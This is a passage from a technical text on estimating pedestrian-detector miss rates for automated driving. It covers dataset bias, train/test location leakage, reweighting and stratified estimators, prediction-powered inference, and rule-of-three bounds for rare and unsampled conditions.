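Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three web-scale collections, which were supposed to be less distinctive: YFCC, which consists of photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. A modern network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. A network with 7,000 adjustable parameters, tiny by current standards, reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He split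 a single collection at random into pretend datasets. The network could then only memorize which dataset each image belonged to, and this became intractable as they added images.

Researchers have since disagreed about what the network recognises. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reduced the images to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each version. A depth map, for example, keeps the geometry of a scene but not its textures. The paper found that the content of the images and the shapes of objects help identify the source.

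In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) point to a more mundane explanation: the three collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested three networks trained to identify which collection an image came from, using meaningless computer-generated textures. When the textures had been enlarged from 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Shrinking every real image to half the standard size and enlarging it again, which disturbs the traces, cut accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. This also blurs the images, so the traces don't account for all of the drop.

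Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images automatically by content alone, without using labels for which collection each came from. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time, and they conclude that the content hardly differs. That conclusion is too strong, because automatic grouping finds the largest contrasts, perhaps between portraits and landscapes, and two collections can contain both in somewhat different proportions.

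The day-and-night example shows how little a score near chance proves. When two collections supply equal numbers of images, the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach is

$$\frac{1 + D_{\text{TV}}}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between them. The example's test set is 0.08 from its target. If the two differed only in their share of night, the best possible classifier would be right 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin, although the miss rate measured on that test set is more than a third too low. A high score can be equally misleading in the other direction, since traces of resizing may have no effect on whether a detector finds a pedestrian.

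The game finds differences, but an analyst still has to connect them to failures. One way is to train a network to distinguish the test set from independent recordings of the service area, then examine the independent images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence. If the detector misses unusually many pedestrians in those images, the test set lacks something that affects detection.

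### Shared streets in training and test sets

The last step splits the data into training and test sets. If both sets contain data from the same streets, this leakage can make the test set more similar to the training data than the data the system will encounter on the road.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured how much training and evaluation locations overlap in two widely used driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Both separate drives by time, so no drive appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. But nuScenes covers only about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 about 17 square kilometres of six American cities, so the cars drove the same streets repeatedly. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%.

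The researchers redivided both collections by location, keeping the mix of neighbourhoods similar in every set. That reduced the overlap to about 1% in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse 2. They then retrained several systems that use a car's cameras to map the lanes, kerbs and crossings around it. The table gives the scores of one of these systems, MapTRv2, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
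|---|---|---|
| Original division | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Divided by location, same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Trained and tested in different cities | 21.4 | 45.5 |

With the original division of the data, another system correctly drew a side road that was hidden from every camera. It had apparently learned to recognise the place and reproduce its map.

More data made the problem worse. With four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, MapTRv2's score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 points on the division by location. The leak also affected design decisions. One method of converting camera images into an overhead view beat a rival by a point on the original division but lost by 1.6 points on the division by location, though the overall ranking of systems stayed largely the same.

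Pedestrian detectors are probably affected less, because the people on a street change between drives even though the street does not. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* accepts that splitting the data by time allows a fair test of object detection. A detector can still benefit from familiar surroundings, for example by learning that a particular post outside a shop is not a person.

Whether the overlap is an error depends on the target population. Suppose a detector misses 1.5% of pedestrians on streets that appear in its training data and 2.5% on other streets, and that 80% of the test set comes from familiar streets. The measured miss rate is then 1.7%. If the cars will spend only 20% of their time on familiar streets, the true rate is 2.3%, and the test understates it. For a shuttle that never leaves the streets in the training data, the true rate is 1.5%, which the same test slightly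 overstates.

Engineers can find exact and near duplicates automatically. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that gives every image a *perceptual hash*, a short code that stays nearly the same when the image changes only slightly, and compares the codes across sets. This works for neighbouring frames, but it would probably not match an image of a junction in sunshine with one of the same junction taken in rain from another lane, so engineers also need the recorded positions.

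### New cities and other hospitals

The bottom row of the table shows the effect of geographic mismatch directly. When moved to unfamiliar cities, MapTRv2 lost 5 points on nuScenes and 10 on Argoverse 2, on top of what it lost when the shared streets were removed. These figures are averages over several ways of grouping the cities. On Argoverse 2, the score ranged from 40.5 to 48.8 depending on which cities the researchers held back. A company that tests in one new city should therefore be careful about applying the result to another.

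Medical imaging has a similar problem. Hospitals differ in their machines, procedures and patients, and a network can detect these differences. Saleknia and Sabokrou cite work by Wachinger and colleagues in which a classifier identified with 71.5% accuracy which dataset a brain scan came from. Adjusting the images reduced the differences between sites while preserving biological variation.

A network can learn to recognise the site where an X-ray was taken instead of the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A network that learns to recognise the portable machine's images will seem to diagnose illness well on every test set from that hospital, but will fail at a hospital that uses the machine for everybody. The accuracy of site identification does not measure how large this failure would be. Measuring it requires running the diagnostic network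 on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the development data, and comparing its errors there with its errors at the hospitals that did.

### An audit of the selection

An assessor who wants to trace the selection in a driving test set could proceed as follows.

1. Ask how many encounters entered and left each step in the table of selection steps, separately for day and night and for any other condition in which the detector is weak.
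2. Lay the GPS tracks and times over the planned service area and hours, and mark the streets and hours with no recordings.
3. Compare the cameras, software versions and cleaning routines of the recording cars with those of the cars that will go into service.
4. Draw a random few hundred encounters from whatever the triggers, editors and annotators left out. Have new annotators label them with the help of later frames, and compare the detector's miss rate on them with its rate on the test set.
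5. Calculate the distance from every test frame to the nearest training frame, and score the distant ones separately.

The fourth item takes the most work but is the most valuable, since it measures $d$. If the detector misses 30% of 200 rescued pedestrians, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 30% from 1%.

Some of the records will often be missing. The assessor should then treat the selection at that step as unknown, because the lack of a deletion log is not evidence that nothing was deleted. If the log gives the number of deletions but the frames are gone, the assessor can still calculate limits on the miss rate. With 3% of encounters deleted and a miss rate of 1.03% on the rest, the true rate is 1.0% if the detector would have found everyone in the deleted frames and 4.0% if it would have found no one. If the number is also missing, the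 test set gives no upper limit for the whole population, and the developers can claim the measured rate only for encounters like those that were kept.

Simulation can partly make up for lost records. Parthasarathy and Johansson trained networks on 50,000 hand-drawn circles and squares, nearly all of them large, bright and central. They then generated shapes of every size, brightness and position and noted where the networks' predictions became uncertain, taking this as a sign that the training set contained nothing similar. Given one shape that the training set covered and one that it did not, the best networks were more certain about the covered shape roughly 85% of the time. However, pedestrians are much harder to simulate than squares, and a network can give a confident wrong answer about something absent from its training data. An assessor could therefore use the method to decide which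 missing conditions to record, but not to certify that none are missing.

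## Correcting an estimate by stratifying and reweighting

An analyst who knows which conditions a test set over-represents can often correct the result without recording new data. The analyst measures the error rate separately in each condition, then averages the rates, weighting each by that condition's share of the target population. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, recognising 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs. Two experienced testers each check it on 1,000 photographs, but one picks mostly cats and the other mostly dogs.

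| | Cats | Dogs | Measured accuracy | After weighting | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 900 | 100 | 94% | 90.7% | 1.6 points |
| Second tester | 100 | 900 | 86% | 90.7% | 1.3 points |
| Random photographs in Germany | 571 | 429 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 0.9 points |

Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the network's accuracy on random photographs from there is 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85%, or 90.7%. Both testers can get this figure by applying the same weights to their own results. Their estimates remain less precise than one from a random sample, because each depends heavily on only 100 photographs of one species. Wiesbrock warns that reweighting test results also requires recalculating their statistical significance.

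### The stratified estimate and its variance

Statisticians call the categories *strata*. Let $p_k$ be the share of category $k$ in the target population, $e_k$ the detector's miss rate there, and $\hat{e}_k$ the rate measured on $n_k$ independent encounters. The stratified estimate and its variance are

$$\hat{p}_{\text{st}} = \sum_k p_k\,\hat{e}_k \qquad \text{Var}(\hat{p}_{\text{st}}) = \sum_k p_k^2\,\frac{e_k(1-e_k)}{n_k}$$

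Weighting each encounter by $p_k/q_k$, where $q_k$ is the category's share of the sample, gives the same estimate. In the day-and-night example, the weights are 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, for daytime encounters and 0.10/0.02, or 5, for night ones. The expected estimate is then 1.90%, the true rate.

Reweighting increases random error. With 1,000 encounters, the standard error rises from 0.34 to 0.73 percentage points. This is because only 20 of the encounters are at night and each now counts five times, so those 20 account for 85% of the variance.

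| | 1,000 encounters | 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error without weighting | 0.80 points | 0.72 points |
| Typical error with weighting | 0.73 points | 0.07 points |
| Effective sample size without weighting | about 290 | about 360 |
| Effective sample size with weighting | about 350 | about 35,000 |

At 1,000 encounters, weighting hardly helps, and below about 800 it increases the typical error. But weighting makes further data useful again, even if the developers keep recording mostly during working hours.

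Small categories can also make the calculated margin of error too narrow. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians at night has a 12% chance of detecting all 20 night pedestrians in the test set. The analyst would then estimate both the night miss rate and its variance as zero, using the standard formula. If the daytime miss rate were estimated at 1%, the overall estimate would be 0.90%, with a 95% interval from 0.34% to 1.46%, well below the true rate of 1.90%.

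### Test sets that are unrepresentative on purpose

A team that sets its own selection probabilities can over-represent dangerous conditions and still get an unbiased estimate. Suppose a recorder switches on at random for 1% of daytime encounters and 10% of night ones. Out of 100,000 encounters it saves about 900 by day, including 9 misses, and 1,000 at night, including 100 misses. The raw miss rate is 109 in 1,900, or 5.7%. But the team knows that each saved daytime encounter represents 100 and each night one represents 10, so it calculates

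$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 100 \times 10}{100{,}000} = 1.90\%$$

This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. With $G_j$ equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_j$ the probability of selecting encounter $j$, its general form is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} \frac{G_j}{\pi_j}$$

An encounter enters the sum with probability $\pi_j$ and gets weight $1/\pi_j$ when it does, so on average it counts once. If the population size $N$ is unknown, the analyst can divide by the sum of the weights instead.

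A test set full of difficult cases can be reweighted to estimate the miss rate on the road if the team chose the cases at random with known probabilities. Clips that an engineer adds because they look frightening have no known selection probability, so the team should leave them out of the average.

Oversampling can even improve the overall estimate. The next table shows how the standard errors in the example depend on how many of 1,000 test encounters are at night.

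| Night encounters | Standard error of the overall miss rate | Standard error of the night miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as recorded) | 0.73 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 (same share as in the target) | 0.42 points | 3.0 points |
| 251 (best for the overall rate) | 0.38 points | 1.9 points |
| 500 | 0.42 points | 1.3 points |

A test set in which half the encounters are at night gives as precise an overall estimate as one with the target population's proportions, and a much more precise estimate for night. The optimum of 251 comes from *Neyman allocation*, which divides the encounters in proportion to $p_k\sqrt{e_k(1-e_k)}$, so categories that are common or whose results vary more get more encounters.

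Neyman allocation requires a guess at the miss rates before the test, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested these methods on a range of image-classification tasks. They grouped the images by a network's predicted probability that the classifier was correct, then labelled a random sample from each group. On CIFAR-10, this matched the precision of simple random sampling with about a tenth of the labels. It needed about a fifth on a collection of car photographs, and it saved no labels on one set of simulated scenes.

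On another collection, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to the images on which the classifier seemed most reliable, where results varied more than predicted. A safety team could make the same mistake by hardly testing the conditions it believes its detector handles well. Fogliato and colleagues recommend allocating labels in proportion to each group's size unless the predictions are well calibrated. Their estimates also apply only to the pool of images they sample, so a pool of office-hours footage gives a precise miss rate for office hours but not for other times.

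In simulation, engineers have full control over which scenarios they test, so they can use *importance sampling*. They draw scenarios from a convenient distribution $g(x)$ and weight each result by $p(x)/g(x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often the scenario occurs in the real world. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out from behind a van, and the detector misses 10% of these pedestrians and no others. The failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If engineers draw 10,000 scenarios at their natural frequency, they can expect ten with a pedestrian behind a van and one miss, so the standard error is as large as the failure rate. If they instead draw half the scenarios from the van cases, they can expect 500 misses, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The expected estimate is still 1 in 10,000, but the standard error falls to about 4% of the failure rate.

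The engineers know $g(x)$ because they programmed it, but they must estimate $p(x)$ from observations of traffic. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle*, object that the resulting failure rate depends heavily on an importance function whose accuracy nobody can generally prove. If the vans in the example really account for one encounter in 500, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and the small standard error does not reflect this discrepancy.

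### When nobody knows the selection probabilities

Most existing driving data passed through routes, triggers and editing decisions that nobody designed as a random sample. An analyst then has to estimate the selection probabilities. Kawano and colleagues describe a common method, which requires a second, random sample of the target population to serve as a reference. The analyst combines the two samples and fits a regression that predicts, from the conditions of an encounter, which sample it came from. The weight for a test encounter is

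$$w(x) = \frac{\Pr(\text{reference} \mid x)}{\Pr(\text{test set} \mid x)}$$

In the day-and-night example, with two samples of equal size, a night encounter has a 10/12 probability of coming from the reference and a 2/12 probability of coming from the test set, so its weight is again 5. This resembles the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, except that the classifier's outputs are converted into weights. A regression can handle many factors at once, whereas cross-tabulating them would leave most categories empty. But if an encounter has a very low estimated probability of coming from the test set, it gets a very large weight, and one pedestrian can dominate the result.

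The reference sample needs only the time, place, weather and whatever else the regression uses. It doesn't need hand-drawn bounding boxes, so it can be much cheaper than a new test set.

Alternatively, the analyst can model the detector's misses. A model $m(x)$, fitted to the test set, predicts the probability of a miss from the conditions, and averaging it over the reference sample gives an overall rate. *Doubly robust* methods combine this with weighting:

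$$\hat{p}_{\text{DR}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } m(x)}_{\text{reference sample}} + \underbrace{\text{weighted average of } \left(G - m(x)\right)}_{\text{test set}}$$

The estimate is approximately right if either the weights or the model is right. Suppose the model is poor and predicts a miss rate of 2% both by day and at night. The true rates are 1 percentage point lower by day and 8 points higher at night, so correct weights give a correction of 0.90 × (−1) + 0.10 × 8 = −0.1 points and an estimate of 1.90%. If instead the model is right but the analyst forgets the weights, the correction is zero and the estimate is still 1.90%. With the poor model and no weights, the correction is −0.82 points and the estimate is 1.18%, the same as with no adjustment.

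Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that such corrections can work for an image dataset. They list the conditions for a valid correction, including that known factors fully determine an image's chance of selection, that this chance is never zero, and that a suitable reference sample exists. They think the last condition is the greatest obstacle for computer vision, because nobody can take a census of all possible images.

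That objection applies strongly to pictures collected from the internet but less to a car company, which can install randomly triggered recorders in its service area. The requirement that known factors explain the selection is harder to meet. The Census Bureau's survey, for instance, still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points after weighting.

### Unlit roads

Every kind of reweighting relies on two assumptions. Each condition in the target must have some chance of entering the sample, because reweighting cannot produce an estimate for a condition with no encounters. Within each category, the detector must also miss the same share of pedestrians in the sample as in the target.

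Suppose half of the night encounters in the example happen on unlit roads, where the detector misses 30% of pedestrians, but the developers recorded only on lit streets.

| | Share of target | True miss rate | Rate the analyst applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Night, lit road | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Night, unlit road | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Overall | 100% | 2.90% | 1.90% |

The weighted estimate is still 1.90%, a full percentage point too low. Recording more night encounters on lit streets would make it more precise but not more accurate. Which of the two assumptions fails depends only on how the analyst defines the categories. If night is a single category, its miss rate differs between the sample and the target population. If the analyst splits night into lit and unlit roads, the sample has no encounters in the unlit category.

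The finer division is better because it lets the analyst see the gap, but it also makes every category smaller, which increases the random error, as with the 20 night encounters. Goldman and Tsotsos note that weighting works best when accuracy differs between categories, so it is worth dividing the data by street lighting but usually not by day of the week.

### Reporting a range

An analyst who knows about the unlit roads but has no recordings from them can report how the result depends on the missing rate. Let $s$ be the share of all encounters that happen on unlit roads at night, and $u$ the unknown miss rate there. The overall miss rate is

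$$1.90\% + s\,(u - 10\%)$$

| | $u$ = 10% | $u$ = 30% | $u$ = 50% | $u$ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ = 2% | 1.90% | 2.30% | 2.70% | 3.70% |
| $s$ = 5% | 1.90% | 2.90% | 3.90% | 6.40% |
| $s$ = 8% | 1.90% | 3.50% | 5.10% | 9.10% |

The last column shows the worst case. To narrow the range, the analyst needs to argue which values are plausible. The analyst might take 10% as the lower end, since unlit roads are unlikely to be easier than lit ones, and set the upper end from the detector's results on the darkest recordings available. If the upper end is 50%, and $s$ is 5% based on maps and traffic counts, the corrected estimate ranges from 1.90% to 3.90%.

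With 100,000 encounters, random error widens the range by less than 0.1 points at each end, so nearly all of the width comes from the unlit roads. Recording 100 random encounters there would narrow the range considerably. If the detector missed 30 of them, the margin of error for $u$ would be about 9 points. Multiplying by the 5% share gives 0.45 points either way, so the range would be about 2.4% to 3.4%.

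The same calculation can also give the largest $u$ that the safety case allows. If the overall miss rate must not exceed 3% and $s$ is 5%, the detector meets the requirement as long as it misses no more than 32% of pedestrians on unlit roads. An assessor may find it easier to judge whether $u$ is at most 32% than to estimate a single value for it.

### Separate rates for separate situations

An overall miss rate can meet its target while the rate for one group exceeds it. In Wiesbrock's example, a train is allowed to overlook a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. Suppose it overlooks light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, but the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the requirement has to hold for each group.

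In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) do something similar for driving conditions. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as a rainy night, and keeps a separate estimate for each. In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to YOLOv12, an object detector they had trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. They counted how many of the people in the dataset's 10,000 validation images the detector found.

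| | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

With $r$ people found and $s$ missed, the estimated share $E$ and the uncertainty score $u$ are

$$E = \frac{r + 2a}{r+s+2} \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

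Here $a$ is the share the analyst would expect to be found without any data, normally 0.5. With $a = 0.5$, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, so 5 out of 22 in fog becomes 6 out of 24.

The pooled figure does not show that the detector may find only a quarter of the people in fog. However, the fog estimate is based on only 22 people. Under the method's own model, the share found could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, and the true uncertainty is larger if several of the 22 appear in the same image. The fog estimate also depends on the starting assumption, rising from 21.7% to 28.3% when $a$ changes from 0.1 to 0.9, while the estimate for clear days barely changes. The data contained only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, so the method's estimate of 33% for that group comes almost entirely from the imaginary counts.

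The miss rates are high partly because every labelled person counts equally. Herd and colleagues point out that missing a nearby person in plain view is more serious than missing someone far away and mostly hidden.

They also combine the situations into one overall figure, weighting each by its frequency. The result is 65.3%, exactly the pooled rate, because the frequencies come from the same images. Weighting categories by their shares of the same sample always gives the pooled rate, so this step doesn't correct for any mismatch between BDD100K and the road.

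The combined figure has an uncertainty score 21 times that of the pooled one. Herd and colleagues take this as evidence that the pooled figure can be overconfident, but the comparison is less convincing than it looks. Two procedures that give the same number for every sample have the same random error, so the larger score comes from the rules for combining situations, not from a less certain average. The pooled margin of error is correct for a population with BDD100K's mix of conditions and independent encounters, but it is misleading for a car in fog or a city with different weather.

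All the evidence came from BDD100K, so the study did not test whether the rates hold in another operating domain. An analyst could still use them for a first estimate. If a new service will encounter 80% of people on clear days, 15% on rainy nights and 5% in fog at dawn or dusk, the detector should find 0.80 × 65.0% + 0.15 × 58.1% + 0.05 × 25.0%, or 62.0%, of them. This assumes that a rainy night there is as difficult as one in BDD100K, which is worth checking because mapping systems have lost accuracy in unfamiliar cities.

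### When the car mistakes the weather

Separate rates also depend on assigning each encounter to the right situation. To test the effect of mistakes, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into two harder situations, snowy nights and foggy dawns. Both estimates rose towards the clear-day figure. The estimate for snowy nights changed only moderately because that situation had plenty of its own data, but even a few misplaced results visibly changed the estimate for foggy dawns.

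Herd and colleagues conclude that such mistakes mainly make the situations look more alike and do not lead to false precision. But their formula implies a worse effect for rare situations. For example, moving 1% of the clear-day results into fog adds about 42 people to the fog results, of whom the detector found about 28.

| Clear-day results misplaced into fog | Estimated share found in fog | Uncertainty score |
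|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.083 |
| 1% | 51% | 0.030 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.004 |

Misplacing 1% doubles the estimate and cuts the uncertainty score by almost two thirds. The engineer would see a better result and what looks like more evidence for it, although the detector is no better in fog.

When the car's classification of the situation is uncertain, the method splits each result among the possible situations by probability. An encounter that is 80% likely to be in rain counts as 0.8 of a result for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. This doesn't solve the problem for rare situations. If the car assigns every clear-day encounter a 1% chance of fog, the split again adds the equivalent of 42 clear-day people to the 22 in fog. An engineer should therefore have someone check the recordings behind any rare category, which takes little time because there are few of them.

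### Prediction-powered inference

Labelling by hand is expensive, so a fleet usually has far more recordings than labels. A large, slow network could label the rest, but it makes mistakes of its own. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small hand-labelled sample to measure those mistakes and subtract them. Let $f$ equal 1 if the labelling network judges that the detector missed the pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and let $G$ be the same judgement by a person. With $M$ machine-labelled encounters and a further $n$ that have both labels, the estimate is

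$$\hat{p}_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f_j - G_j\right)$$

The estimator's variance is approximately $\sigma^2_{f-G}/n + \sigma^2_f/M$. When $M$ is large, the second term almost vanishes, so the precision depends mainly on how often the machine and the person disagree.

Suppose the labelling network puts the detector's miss rate at 1% by day, which is correct, but at 4% at night instead of 10%, because in the dark it often misses the same people as the detector. Its labels on 100,000 representative encounters give an overall miss rate of 1.30%, with a 95% interval from 1.23% to 1.37%. The interval is narrow but excludes the true rate of 1.90%. On 1,000 random encounters that people have also labelled, the network's figure is on average 0.60 points too low, and adding this difference to 1.30% gives a corrected estimate of 1.90%. If the person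 and the network disagree on 1% of encounters, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 0.32 points, compared with 0.43 for the hand labels alone. Matching that precision with hand labels alone would take about 1,850 of them.

Bias in the labelling network does not bias the result, but the small sample must be a random sample of the same population as the large one, and the large one must represent the target population. The table shows the example's result when either condition fails.

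| Machine-labelled encounters | Hand-labelled encounters | Machine's figure | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at night | 10% at night | 1.30% | +0.60 points | 1.90% |
| 10% at night | 2% at night | 1.30% | +0.12 points | 1.42% |
| 2% at night | 2% at night | 1.06% | +0.12 points | 1.18% |

In the second row, the hand-labelled encounters come from office hours, when the labelling network makes few mistakes, so the correction is too small. Weighting the night encounters by 5 and the day encounters by 0.92 would restore the correction to its proper size. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to known mismatches of this kind. In the third row, both samples come from office hours, and the 100,000 machine labels reproduce the test set's original error.

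Estimating a detector's miss rate poses a further difficulty, because the team must know when a pedestrian was present. If the team uses the labelling network to list encounters, the list leaves out pedestrians whom both networks overlook. The team can avoid this by sampling short clips of driving and having human annotators label every pedestrian in a random selection of them. The method then gives corrected estimates of misses per clip and pedestrians per clip, and dividing the first by the second gives the miss rate.

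If the machine's labels are poor, subtracting their errors can add more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic therefore added a tuning factor $\lambda$ in *PPI++* (2023). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the tuned estimate as

$$\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(G_j - \lambda f_j\right)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 uses only the hand labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and a good choice of $\lambda$ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the hand labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and software for calculating how many hand labels a study needs.

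Survey statisticians have long used the basic formula, which they call the *difference estimator*. Fogliato and colleagues found that it gives about the same precision as stratified sampling when both use the same predictions, and that combining them adds almost no further precision. A team can therefore stratify if it has not yet chosen which images to label, or use the difference estimator if it already has a random labelled sample.

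Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on several scientific problems, three of which involved images. They needed 189 hand labels instead of 449 to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, and 21 instead of 35 to show that the Amazon had lost forest. They also counted plankton in images from 2014 using hand labels from 2013, correcting for a change in how common plankton were relative to other matter. In all three cases, the machine's labels alone gave an interval that missed the true value.

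Recent applications to driving mostly measure how well the car drives rather than how many pedestrians its detector misses. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a closely related technique, *control variates*, with a simulator in place of the labelling network. It reconstructs real drives in simulation and uses the paired results to correct a larger set of simulated ones. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 real samples gave as narrow an interval as 807 would have given without the simulator. The gain was this large because the simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995. The gain for miss rates would be much smaller if the simulator rendered pedestrians less accurately than it reproduced the motion of cars.

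*X4Val* (2026) addresses a case closer to a changed target population. It estimates how far a motion planner's predicted path strays from the actual one in Germany, which it treats as a new market with little testing. A learned model predicts the error from the front camera's image and the car's speed and acceleration. The same approach could estimate a pedestrian detector's miss rate in a new country, but it would still need some randomly chosen, hand-labelled encounters from that country. Some methods estimate performance after a shift without new labels, but *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that they lack the statistical guarantees that regulators require.

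## Bounding rare failures and conditions that were never sampled

The standard margin of error is not useful when a test produces no failures, as when the detector found all 20 night pedestrians. An analyst can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a detector fails on a share $p$ of encounters, and a tester draws $n$ encounters independently from the target population. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small medical trials:

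$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. For a 99% bound it becomes 4.6. Drug regulators use this *rule of three* when a side effect never appears in a trial, and medical writers have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For the 20 night pedestrians, the exact bound is 13.9%, which is above the true rate of 10%.

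When encounters are drawn at random from the target population, the rule also covers conditions missing from the sample. If a test on 30,000 random encounters produces no failures, it bounds the overall failure rate at 1 in 10,000, even though the sample will miss many rare conditions. If those conditions were common and dangerous enough to push the rate above that bound, the test would probably have produced at least one failure.

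### One failure in 100 million hours

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) applies the target of one failure in 100 million hours to safety-relevant perception errors by a car's sensors. If errors occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. By the rule of three, showing that the sensors meet the target therefore takes $3/\lambda$, or 300 million hours, without an error. A thousand test cars driving day and night would need 34 years. A single error in that time would raise the requirement to 474 million hours.

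The software would also have to stay the same throughout. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that software updates may come weekly and that each one could invalidate earlier experience. In one week, the thousand cars drive 168,000 hours. A week without errors therefore shows only that the current version makes at most one error per 56,000 hours, which is about 1,800 times the target rate.

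Berk and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the error rate before the test, and updates it with the results. For a target of one error in 10 million hours, they require 19.2 million error-free hours, compared with 30 million under the rule of three. The reduction comes entirely from their prior, which favours low error rates more than a flat prior does. With a flat prior, their method gives the same answer as the rule of three.

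They also show that 95% confidence is easy to misread. Suppose companies test systems at 95% confidence, and only 20% of those systems meet the target. If half of the systems that meet it pass, and 5% of the others pass by luck, then 4 of every 14 systems that pass are too dangerous.

Redundant sensors can shorten the test if their errors are nearly unrelated. Berk and colleagues model three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, so perception fails only when at least two are wrong at once. If an error in one sensor means a 1% chance of an error in another, the vote fails about 3% as often as a single sensor. About 9 million error-free hours per sensor would then be enough. But engineers would also have to measure that 1%, and heavy snow that the test cars never drove in might blind all three sensors at once.

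### Conditions with no chance of selection

The rule of three does not cover conditions that the sampling excluded. The developers who collected data only on lit streets would never have recorded a pedestrian on an unlit road, however long they drove.

Let $u$ now stand for the share of the target population that had no chance of selection. The test limits the failure rate in the rest of the population to about $3/n$. If nothing is known about failures in the missing share, the detector might fail on all of it, so the overall failure rate $p$ satisfies only

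$$p \;\le\; (1-u)\,\frac{3}{n} + u \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n} + u$$

With $u$ at 1 in 10,000, the bound falls as follows.

| Encounters without a failure | Bound on the sampled part, per 10,000 | Bound on the whole population, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 | 11 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 300,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

No amount of testing brings the bound below 1 in 10,000. A share that small is easy to overlook, since it amounts to 53 minutes a year for a car that drives around the clock. To meet the target of one error in 100 million hours, the thousand-car fleet could spend only one hour every 11 years in the missing conditions if each car made one error an hour there.

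Evidence about the missing conditions helps much more than further testing elsewhere. If the failure rate in the missing conditions is at most $r$, the bound becomes $3/n + ur$. Suppose the team draws 300 random encounters from those conditions and the detector handles them all. Then $r$ is at most 1%, and the missing share adds at most 1 in a million to the bound. The two 95% bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. The team can also reduce $u$ by keeping the car out of the missing conditions, if the car reliably recognises them.

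### Estimating the share nobody has seen

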